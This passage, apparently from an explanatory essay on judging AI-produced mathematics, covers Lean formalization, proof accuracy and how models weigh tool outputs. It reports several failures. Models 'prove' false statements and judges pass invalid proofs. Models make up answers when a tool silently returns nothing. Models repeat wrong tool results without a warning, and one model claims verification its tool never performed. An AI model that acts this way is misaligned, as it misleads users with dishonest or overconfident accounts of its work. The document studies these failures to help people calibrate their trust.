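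Experts also make these mistakes. After Browning and colleagues had written and reviewed their 50 statements, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives a positive quantity an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm and the limit are both 0, so the theorem fails.

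No audit has measured how often formal statements are wrong in the Lean projects that AI systems now produce. But if 22% of experts' statements had mistakes after a careful review, a reader should expect at least a one in ten chance of a mistake in a new research-level statement that nobody has audited. Most such mistakes will be easy to fix.

### Reading, testing and translating back

Expert review works best when the statement was written before the proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked the Lean community to prepare trusted statements of open problems in advance. Timothy Chow pointed out in the ensuing discussion that this suits famous conjectures, but an ordinary referee would find it very hard to check an obscure theorem from a new preprint.

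Some recent results have benefited from such preparation. Formal Conjectures already contained the statements that people used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem. The Riemann hypothesis is in an even better position because its statement was already in mathlib. Eleven months before Alpöge announced his proof, Elliot Glazer remarked in the same discussion that people had probably scrutinised that statement thoroughly. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof, so there is little reason to doubt that Lean checked the right claim.

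Another way to check a definition is to prove facts that should follow from it. Someone who tried to prove that x + 1 meets the definition of odd coefficients, for example, would fail. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests and supporting facts of this kind. They can't cover every case, but they catch many of the mistakes that come from 0 and other extreme values.

AI provers can do some of this testing by trying to disprove statements. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran one on 236 supposedly open problems from the collection. It settled eight, two only after someone had corrected the statement, and found short disproofs that exposed other errors. One statement, a version of the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, lacked the condition that any two points lie in regions that don't overlap. Without that condition, some strange spaces make the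 statement false.

Another method is to translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues tested an automated version, using one AI system to translate competition problems into Lean and another to judge the translations this way. When the translator had up to 128 attempts at each problem, the judge passed about 97%, but human readers passed only about 66%.

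The number of attempts seems to be a large part of the problem. On one half of the problems, with a single attempt each, the judge passed 50% and people passed 55%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge passed 97.5% and people passed only 63%. Each extra attempt was another chance for the judge to accept a wrong translation. These models were from 2025, and newer ones should be much better judges, but repeated attempts will make any imperfect judge look more reliable than it is.

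AI readers are more useful for finding suspicious statements than for approving them. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, though about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. An expert can dismiss a false alarm quickly, so the warnings are still a good way to decide which statements to read first.

Translating a whole formal proof back into prose can reveal a different mismatch, between the formal proof and the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) recounts how its authors found a gap in a proof by ChatGPT after Aristotle had already produced a complete Lean version. They translated the Lean proof into prose and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The theorem was true, but Lean had never checked ChatGPT's argument.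 Asher similarly found that intermediate results in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem don't always match the papers they come from, although the final statement is correct.

### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works well for ruling out many kinds of mistake. Suppose the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, so it could have no valid proof.

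A proof doesn't reveal mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. If a definition were loose enough to cover many other groups besides the right one, every simple group would still be on the list. In the worst case, one entry could cover all simple groups, and the theorem would be trivial.

The audit of Formal Conjectures gives a rough idea of how a proof should change our confidence that a formal statement is correct. If a system proved all 96 provable statements, 10 of them would be misstated, so the share of misstatements would fall from 14% to about 10%. But if the problems were so hard that the system proved all three weak statements and only a tenth of the correct ones and of those with minor changes, it would have proved about 12 statements. Nearly 4 of these, or 30%, would be misstated, so a proof would be evidence that something was wrong with the statement.

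A surprisingly easy proof should therefore raise suspicion. *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) reports testing a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 297 supposedly unsolved problems. The model solved only one, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau then pointed out that it had proved a trivial limit already in the literature, which someone had mislabelled as open. By contrast, the known proof of the classification runs to over ten thousand pages. If a formal proof follows it and uses detailed properties of the classified groups, a loose definition would probably make some step fail.

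The inference is also weak when the same system writes the statement and the proof. Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a statement can let a solver prove it on a technicality, particularly if AI also wrote the statement. A system that is allowed to revise the statement whenever a proof fails will tend to end up with one it can prove, even if it is no longer the intended theorem. The definitions of the sporadic groups come from an AI-generated library, so Axiom's success is much better evidence that they are correct if they were fixed before its system began the proof.

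## Language models as sources of mathematical claims

Ruth asks a language model whether an inequality holds for all whole numbers, and it returns a two-page argument concluding that it does. She can't follow the argument, and there is no Lean file for a computer to check, so she has to judge the answer by its source. She needs to know how often this model is right about problems of this kind, whether it expresses less confidence when it is wrong, and whether her question hinted at the answer she wanted.

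### How often the answers are right

Models do best on questions with short answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a testing project that turns results from new research papers into questions with answers such as a number or a formula. GPT-5.5 got 74% of them right in the spring. The website LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 91% on a set of 49 questions from June.

Full proofs are harder. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians set research problems and experts judge the solutions. OpenAI tried all ten problems in the first batch, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts accepted about five of the solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that on the second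 batch, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of ten right and the best system got six or seven. Stronger models have come out since, so Ruth can expect better odds from a current one.

But a score like this counts problems solved, and Ruth already has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it. The share of problems a model solves can be very different from the share of its answers that are right. In a forum thread started by root-parent, one reader went through the results of 2,000 attempts each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Both models gave an answer about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5's answers were right 75% of the time and Opus's only 22%, although Opus was still credited with solving 40% of the problems, presumably because it had many tries at each. The two models declined to answer about equally often, so a model that sometimes declines may still be unreliable when it does answer.

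A model's stated confidence can probably give Ruth some evidence about whether it is correct, although *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which presents tools for using models in economic theory, treats a model's confidence as uninformative. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to judge statements from research papers, then tested it on pairs of a true statement and a version altered to be false. It gave both statements the same verdict in 59% of pairs. When its verdicts differed, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for statements taken singly, so a difference in verdicts was evidence that it was right. Before the training, however, the same model was right in only about 40% of the pairs where its verdicts differed. Ruth would have to test the calibration of the model she uses on questions whose answers she can look up.

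### What three retractions show about 722 papers

OpenAI's October release is the largest collection of machine-written proofs so far. The company's model tried about 4,000 problems, and the 722 papers in the release report results on 372 of them. OpenAI warned at the time that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

The sign error behind the three retractions was found within a day. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more papers within days, but had retracted no others by mid-November.

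Three papers are 0.4% of the release, or about 0.8% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code. Neither figure is an error rate, because a paper is retracted only after someone finds an error. If an expert needs two weeks to check a paper, checking all 400 in the five weeks to mid-November would have kept 160 experts busy full time. If experts had closely checked only 40 of them, three bad papers would mean an error rate of 7.5% among those 40.

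The three retractions also came from a single mistake. Other papers in the release depend on each other too. Leech and colleagues point out that one of the release's most important results, on whether a program can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed at the time. Errors will therefore tend to come in clusters, and the first cluster is a poor guide to the total number of errors.

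None of the three papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean prevents mistakes. About 55% of all the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake had about a 55% chance of starting in one of those papers even if Lean made no difference.

OSVerify, a checking system built by Liu and collaborators, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Small errors may therefore be in nearly every paper, while false main results are much rarer. It is hard to tell from eleven papers how much rarer. Even if 24% of such papers had a false main result, a sample of eleven would include none of them about 5% of the time. OpenAI may also have taken more care over its most prominent results. The evidence is consistent with anywhere from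 1% to 20% of papers without Lean code having a main result that is false or unproved.

Praise from experts is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it may seem. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, warns that favourable reports can make a question seem settled when their writers reconstructed only some of the arguments. It also cautions that an objection isn't evidence of a defect until someone has checked it against the manuscript.

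### How often people are wrong

Human mathematicians also publish wrong proofs, and some errors go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, so five weeks without another retraction is weak evidence that no other errors remain.

Of the papers that Browning and colleagues formalized from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, seven (14%) had a theorem that lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. This gives a rough error rate for human work, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The AI models that found the gaps were checking the formal statements, not the proofs, so 14% is not the rate of wrong proofs. It does suggest that small, repairable errors are common in the best human work as well as in OpenAI's.

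Authors' corrections to their own preprints also provide examples of human errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes MathErrataBench, a test for AI reviewers that starts from such corrections. These corrections can't provide an error rate either, because they include only the mistakes that authors noticed.

Experts also miss errors when they read machine-written mathematics. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes asking two models to write an introduction to a topic in algebra from some classic papers. He read it through and passed it to a company developing a tool for formalizing mathematics. By the next day the tool had found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, and Buzzard agreed that the claim was wrong.

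### False statements that models "prove"

MathArena also tests how models respond when asked to prove something false. Its testers take a statement from the summary of a new paper, change it so that it must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or reports that it can't find a proof. In 2025, the strongest model on an earlier test of this kind, which used statements from competitions, still "proved" about 29% of the false statements. Research statements turned out to be harder.

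*Beyond Benchmarks* gives results for 87 statements from the spring of 2026. They put a limit on how much Ruth should believe a claim merely because a model has produced a proof of it:

| Model | "Proved" a false statement | Highest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 1.05 |

The last column assumes that the model always produces a proof when the statement is true, which is the most favourable case. If Ruth starts at even odds, a proof can raise her confidence to at most 78% if it comes from GPT-5.5 and 51% if it comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who can follow the proof will learn more from reading it. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, so skill at proving true statements doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The figures may already be out of date, since OpenAI's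 score on the test nearly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

The wording of the request matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested their small model on 61 of MathArena's false statements, using two versions of the request. Before training, it passed about 15% when asked to prove the statement and 40% in the "disprove" version. After training, it passed 19% and 87%, respectively.

Every statement in the test that produced the 87% figure was false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used a set of 200 true and 200 false statements. The trained model labelled 79% of the false statements false, but also 51.5% of the true ones. Its verdict of "false" has a Bayes factor of only about 1.5 in favour of the statement being false. Before training, the factor was 0.99, so the verdict provided almost no evidence. If Ruth was 95%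 sure of a published theorem and the trained model labelled it false, she should still be more than 92% sure of it.

Liu advises users to write "prove or disprove" when a statement may be false. This removes the most obvious hint about which answer the user expects, but a user who has already argued at length that the statement should be true has given many others.

### Repeated answers, second models and judges

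If Ruth asks the same model again and gets the same answer, she can mostly rule out a random slip, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Liu reports tests of OSVerify that come closest to measuring such repeated mistakes in prose proofs. The tests used a fairly weak model to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability. It judged 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to First Proof problems, voting sixteen times on each, with the passing mark set so that it rejected no more than 5% of the valid ones.

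The votes still passed 64% of the invalid solutions. If more votes wouldn't lower that rate, a pass can't have a Bayes factor above 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6. Starting from even odds, a pass can raise Ruth's confidence to at most 61%. For comparison, the common fault of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example left a ceiling of 999 to 1. A rejection is much more informative. The votes rejected 36% of the invalid solutions and at most 5% of the valid ones, so a rejection has a Bayes factor of at least 7 against the proof.

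Changing the procedure helped more than repeating it. In OSVerify, one copy of the model splits a solution into pieces and proposes specific errors, and another decides whether each error is real. With the same weak model, OSVerify accepted 42% of the invalid solutions, and further training lowered this to 38%. On problems from an undergraduate competition, the trained version accepted only 10% of the invalid solutions, compared with 62% for voting.

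A second model from another company may be little better as a check than a second answer from the first, because different models learn from much of the same text. In the missile-interceptor experiment with AI systems, changing the model often made no difference. Liu describes a case from a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places. If each of the twelve rounds had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all of them would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases. Either the error was very hard to spot or the models tended to miss the same things, and in both cases a thirteenth round of the same kind would have helped little. Liu chose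 the case to show the value of OSVerify, so it doesn't indicate how often repeated checks miss an error in this way.

Different models can still help each other find proofs. According to Scientific American, the best system on the second First Proof batch used the same ChatGPT model as the one that solved four or five problems, but could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. The batch had only ten problems, so the improvement could partly be luck.

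Models also grade other models' proofs. MathArena had three of them grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and people then reviewed the grades. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions received a final mark of 47%. GPT-5.4 had also given them 47%, but Claude had given them 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66%. Gemini also marked its own solutions too high, at 86% instead of 74%, but it was even more generous to Claude, so favouritism alone doesn't explain its marks. All three judges were within a point of the final mark of 95% for GPT-5.4's solutions, but these contained few errors to miss, so a judge's record on good proofs is a poor guide to how well it would catch a bad one.

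Some judges have done much worse. *Theorist Toolbox* cites a 2026 study in which model judges gave nearly perfect scores to derivations that used invented algebraic facts to reach the required conclusion. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that an automatic check of references accepted one by matching it to a paper on gravitational waves that shared an author's surname. That study covers eight proofs and one human reader, which its author acknowledges is too few to estimate an error rate.

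### When a model finds no proof

A model's failure to prove a claim is weak evidence against the claim unless the model would probably have proved it if it were true. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. Suppose a model can prove 10% of the true claims of some kind and never presents a proof of a false one. If Ruth is 50% sure of such a claim and the model fails to prove it, she should still be 47% sure. If the model could prove 90% of the true claims, the same failure should lower her confidence to 9%.

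Whether a language model proves a result depends on both the model and how people run it. Liu reports that three mathematicians using the ordinary web interface could not get GPT-6 Astra Pro to prove a result in algebraic geometry, even after many rounds of expert guidance. Pharos, a system that runs several copies of a model and keeps a shared record of the facts they have established, found a proof with GPT-6 Astra in just under 20 hours without help. A model's failure to prove a statement is therefore weak evidence about whether the statement is true unless one knows how much effort went into the attempt.

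Failing to find a counterexample is different from failing to find a proof, because a model may be good at one search and bad at the other. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, collected 4,707 false statements from undergraduate mathematics, each with a program that checks proposed counterexamples. They report that models often prove a theorem but can't refute a false statement that closely resembles it. A small model recognised 27% of true theorems before training, none after training only on counterexamples, and 66% after further training that rewarded correct outcomes.

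The strongest models are far better at finding counterexamples. In July GPT-5.6 Sol found one that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, on which Buzzard had once spent a week. He refused to read the 12-page prose version and asked for a formal proof. Another model wrote one within hours, and he checked it in less than five minutes. Counterexamples also account for 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. If a model with this record searches hard for a counterexample and finds none, Ruth has some reason to believe the claim, provided the model would probably have found a counterexample if one existed. She should also ask it for a proof. If it fails to find one, that is some evidence against the claim, and the two failures may largely cancel out.

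## How language models weigh what their tools return

Ruth asks a language model for 738 × 467. The model can work out the product itself, or it can write a one-line program, run it and read the output. If it does both, it may get two different answers, and Ruth usually sees only the one it reports. How much she should trust that answer depends on how well the model chooses between the two.

### Four cases and two fixed rules

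Suppose a model answers 90% of some kind of question correctly by itself, and its tool is right 99% of the time, independently of the model. Out of 1,000 questions, we expect:

| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | Questions | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 891 | give the shared answer |
| right | wrong | 9 | keep its own answer |
| wrong | right | 99 | switch to the tool's answer |
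| wrong | wrong | 1 | report the conflict and give no answer |

Out of 1,000 answers, a model that always followed the tool would get 990 right, and one that always ignored it would get 900 right. A model that always chose correctly between the tool's answer and its own would get 999 right. If the tool were right only 80% of the time, the figures would be 800, 900 and 980. So neither fixed rule suits every tool, and neither can be right more often than the better of the two sources.

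Following a good tool is still a sensible default. In the first example, when exactly one of the two answers is right, the tool's answer is the right one 11 times out of 12. A model needs a strong reason to keep its own answer, such as the tool returning a value for 738 × 467 that ends in 1, when the product must end in 6.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured the cases separately. They asked five models 542 factual questions, first making each model give its best guess without a tool, then supplying a tool's answer that they had deliberately made right or wrong. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

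The four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases when the tool was wrong. When only the tool was right, they switched to its answer in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0%, which is close to always following the tool. When a model's own answer was wrong, its agreement with the tool had a Bayes factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 in favour of the tool being right, so such a model provides little check on its tool. Some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, which it is reasonable to give up, but two people read 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool's answer and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

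### Wrong results that models pass on

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each problem came with a calculator result that the researchers had made wrong by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models' accuracy fell far below what they achieved without a calculator, by as much as 47%.

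A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models. When they reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Gemini 1.5's from 93% to 95%. Without step-by-step reasoning, Command-R did slightly worse with the warning. The larger models were also good at deciding whether to accept or reject a result, and they rejected most wrong results even for sums they couldn't solve. Once warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

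Those models are long out of date, but newer ones make the same mistake. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 one-step calculations, such as a product or a logarithm. Each model wrote its own code, and the test software then multiplied or divided every number in the code's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half the problems it also reversed the sign.

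The models got 85% of these calculations right without the tool. When the tool returned an altered result, they repeated it for 33.5% of the problems they could solve by themselves, and for about half of those in which the sign stayed the same. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano was right 94% of the time alone but gave up 60% of its correct answers, while Muse-Glimmer-30B gave up about 5%. Even when the output was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, the models repeated it about a quarter of the time.

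The models could often have rejected the wrong output. When Yang and colleagues showed six of them the same wrong outputs as text supplied by the user, the share that ended up in the final answer fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two versions also differed in other ways, including that only the tool version instructed the models to use the code tool. Still, the drop is large given that the outputs were identical. A user who doubts a result may want to paste it into a new conversation and ask whether it is right.

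When two Qwen models gave the altered result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. But across the code and search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning to the user. The absence of a warning is therefore very weak evidence that the result is right, with a Bayes factor of at most about 1.04.

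Models accepted wrong tool results more often on facts than on arithmetic. When Yang and colleagues altered web search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, the 14 models dropped 56% of the answers they had got right without searching. For example, all of them had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after a doctored search. The models dropped over half of their correct answers even on questions whose answers never change. Preferring a search result to memory makes sense for facts that may have changed since a model's training cut-off.

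The strongest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Yang and colleagues tested these four only on search. They repeated the false answer about half the time and dropped 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without searching, which is better than the 14-model average but far from good. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. Newer models will do better at the arithmetic, but GPT-5.4-nano's results show that a model can be good at arithmetic and still repeat a wrong result.

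Longer tasks give a model more chances to catch an error. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) asked models questions about small tables of data and altered what the tools returned, but not the tables. For example, a tool might attach the highest revenue, $450,000, to the wrong store, and the model could discover this by checking the original rows. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini did correctly fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools.

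If the tool gave a false result only once, running the whole task again was a good remedy. When the tool kept giving false results, models sometimes ran a check that had the same fault as the first result, got another false result and accepted it.

### Errors with and without a message

Models respond much better when a tool reports that it has failed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel. In most trials, one tool call went wrong, returning either an error message or a believable but false value (a silent error).

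The models treated an explicit failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a silent error as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the tool had worked. They were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to report a problem after a silent error as after a correct result (a Bayes factor of about 2.2), so a reported problem is weak evidence of a silent error, though enough to justify checking the result. Another language model classified the models' written responses, and it agreed with a human reader in 86% of the cases they both judged.

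Three of the six models were "reasoning" versions, which write out a long deliberation before they act. The rate at which they detected failures was 9 percentage points lower than for the ordinary versions of the same models. They changed their next step more often but were no better at finishing the task.

Kraishan also instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. This made no difference, as they detected 60.6% of silent errors without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The warning about the calculator may have worked better because those models had only one result to assess, whereas these had to detect an error in the middle of a longer task. Yang and colleagues found an intermediate effect when they instructed models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The share of altered code results that the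 models passed on fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool worked.

A missing error message can lead a model to make up a value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 tasks in which the tool never returned anything usable. No model gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but up to 45.3% of answers were dishonest when it reported "ok" with an empty, outdated or cut-off value. Tool builders can therefore prevent many false answers by making their tools report failures.

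A model can also overestimate what a tool has checked, even when the tool works perfectly. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to judge evidence that was physically impossible given the locations involved. It called an evidence-verification tool that doesn't test for physical impossibility, then declared the timestamps verified and "in full alignment".

### Correct results that models ignore

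*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure. Its models write Python code partway through solving a competition problem, read the output and then continue reasoning. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had already reached by reasoning.

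Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 32,000 of these solutions. They covered four models and four sets of problems, and at least 15% of each model's wrong answers on each set came from ignoring a correct result. Between 40% and 60% of wrong answers contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its reasoning.

Their remedy uses the model's confidence while it writes the code. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the highest of these probabilities at the first step of the code, p₂ the highest at the second, and so on for n tokens, then the confidence in the code is:

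C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean, which low values reduce more than they reduce an ordinary average. For a program of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, C is about 0.956. If the last probability were 0.95, C would be about 0.973.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.96. If C is at least that high, their software inserts an instruction to believe the result into the model's reasoning. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to consider improving the code or changing the approach. In eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points without further training. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well.

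The formula measures the model's confidence as it turns the problem into code, so it can flag a doubtful translation. It does not measure whether the computer ran the code correctly. If the computer malfunctioned, the software would still accept the wrong output from a confidently written program.

### Why models seem to trust tools both too much and too little

The experiment with altered outputs and the one with ignored results differed in how much could go wrong in the code. A program that multiplies two numbers is very unlikely to be wrong, so if its output looks odd, the fault is probably in the tool. A program for a competition problem depends on a long chain of reasoning, so a surprising output may well mean that the code is wrong, and some doubt about the output is reasonable. Who wrote the code doesn't explain the difference in results, because the models wrote their own code in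 both experiments.

The subject also mainly affects how much models trust a tool's output. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the same models gave up correct answers more often for search results than for arithmetic results, but did so far too often with both.

Size doesn't explain the difference either, because the studies disagree about its effect:

- Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally passed on fewer false results, though not with every tool.
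- Varlamov and colleagues tried one model with 70 billion parameters, which kept 21% of its correct answers, a little more than the small ones. But it was worse at declining to answer when the tool reported an error.
- Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave three models a neural network as a tool for a classification task. The two larger ones agreed with it at least 96% of the time, and the smallest only 60%. The smallest gained nothing from this, since its departures from the tool cost it accuracy.
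- Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found that three smaller models almost never favoured a wrong tool over a correct memory. GPT-4o did so about 42% of the time, and it made the opposite mistake equally often, so it chose only a little better than a coin toss.

Training is a more plausible cause. The models that ignored their code were all trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct final answer, and some were told they could choose whether to believe the code's output. The models in the altered-output experiment were told to use the tool. But nobody has run the same models through both experiments, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from training and how much from instructions.

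The studies may disagree largely because they counted different cases. In one set of experiments, the tool always returned a wrong result, so the researchers could only find too much trust. Xu and colleagues used a working tool and searched the models' wrong answers for cases where the tool had returned a correct result, so they were likely to find too little trust.

A single habit could produce both findings. Suppose a model's code gives the right result for 90% of some hard problems and its reasoning for 60%, independently, and the model follows the code 80% of the time when the two disagree. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get 160 wrong: 72 because it ignored a correct result, 48 because it followed a wrong one, and 40 because both were wrong. Ignoring the code would then account for 45% of its errors, and when it chose wrongly between a right and a wrong answer, it would usually have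 followed its own reasoning, which fits the findings of Xu and colleagues. But if someone altered the code's output every time, the same model would give up 80% of its correct answers.

This model would get 900 problems right instead of 840 if it always accepted its code's results, so on average it relies on the code too little. Its main weakness is that it is just as likely to follow a wrong result as a right one. A user told that a model "defers to its tools in 80% of conflicts" can't tell whether that is good or bad without knowing how reliable the tool is.

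Yang and colleagues tested whether models take a source's reliability into account. They labelled false search results with a reliability score and told six models to consider it. The models repeated 73.7% of the false answers labelled 0.95 and 71.5% of those labelled 0.10. A model that gave the scores much weight would have repeated far fewer of the answers labelled 0.10.

### Confidence in wrong answers

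A model that can't choose well between two answers could still help Ruth by being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, studied how tools affect this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared the model without a tool, the model with a tool, and a version trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The table gives the average confidence each stated on questions that all three got wrong.

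| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (Natural Questions), web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Facts (HotpotQA), web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mixed maths (MATH-500), code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code often fails with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. This fits the finding that models respond to error messages more than to content. But the search questions were about facts and the code questions about mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. The table also leaves out correct answers, so running code may have lowered the model's confidence in those too.

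Even when the trained version ran code, its confidence was still much too high to be a useful guide. It solved only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems, yet its stated confidence was 87% on the wrong answers in the table.

### Training models to judge their tools

Training can make a model resist wrong tools, but often by making it distrust all tools. Varlamov and colleagues trained four models to give the correct answer whether the tool was right or wrong, using examples in which it was right half the time. After one form of this training, Google's Gemma model kept a correct answer 17 points more often and followed correct tools 5.6 points more often, so it had become better at telling correct tools from wrong ones. Mistral's model kept its correct answers 42 points more often but followed correct tools 28 points less often. Qwen's model followed both correct and wrong tools more often, by almost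 the same amount.

In 19 of 20 combinations of a model with a training method or special instructions, the intervention also made the model less likely to decline to answer when the tool had failed or the question had no answer. Testing only resistance to wrong tools would have missed this. Yang and colleagues had even less success with several standard training methods on search, where the best consistent method reduced the use of false results by at most 4.7 points.

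Xuan and colleagues trained models to state accurate confidence. The simplest reward they tried gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty called the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, the penalty is (1 − q)² for a correct answer and q² for a wrong one.

This penalty rewards honesty. If a model's answers to some kind of question are right 70% of the time, it gets the lowest average penalty by stating 0.7. That penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, compared with 0.25 if it states 0.5 and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

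But the reward gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. If it has a 10% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.1, it earns 0.01 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. After this training, the smallest model answered 22% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 43% after ordinary training for search. Its calibration looked excellent, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9 points instead of 53. This was largely because it gave wrong answers and correctly stated that they were probably wrong.

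Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that always scores right answers above wrong ones. In a version with equal weights, a right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer loses q². A right answer then earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the model's confidence q. The model still earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success now earns 0.11 points on average, 11 times as much as before.

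With a reward of this kind, the same model was right on 45.5% of the factual questions, slightly more than after ordinary training, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 53 points to 30. The method also helped with mathematics and code. On MATH-500 the gap fell from 15 points to 6, but on the harder AIME 2024 problems it was still 57 points, down from 69. The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the method works as well on much larger ones.

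## Sources that may be trying to mislead

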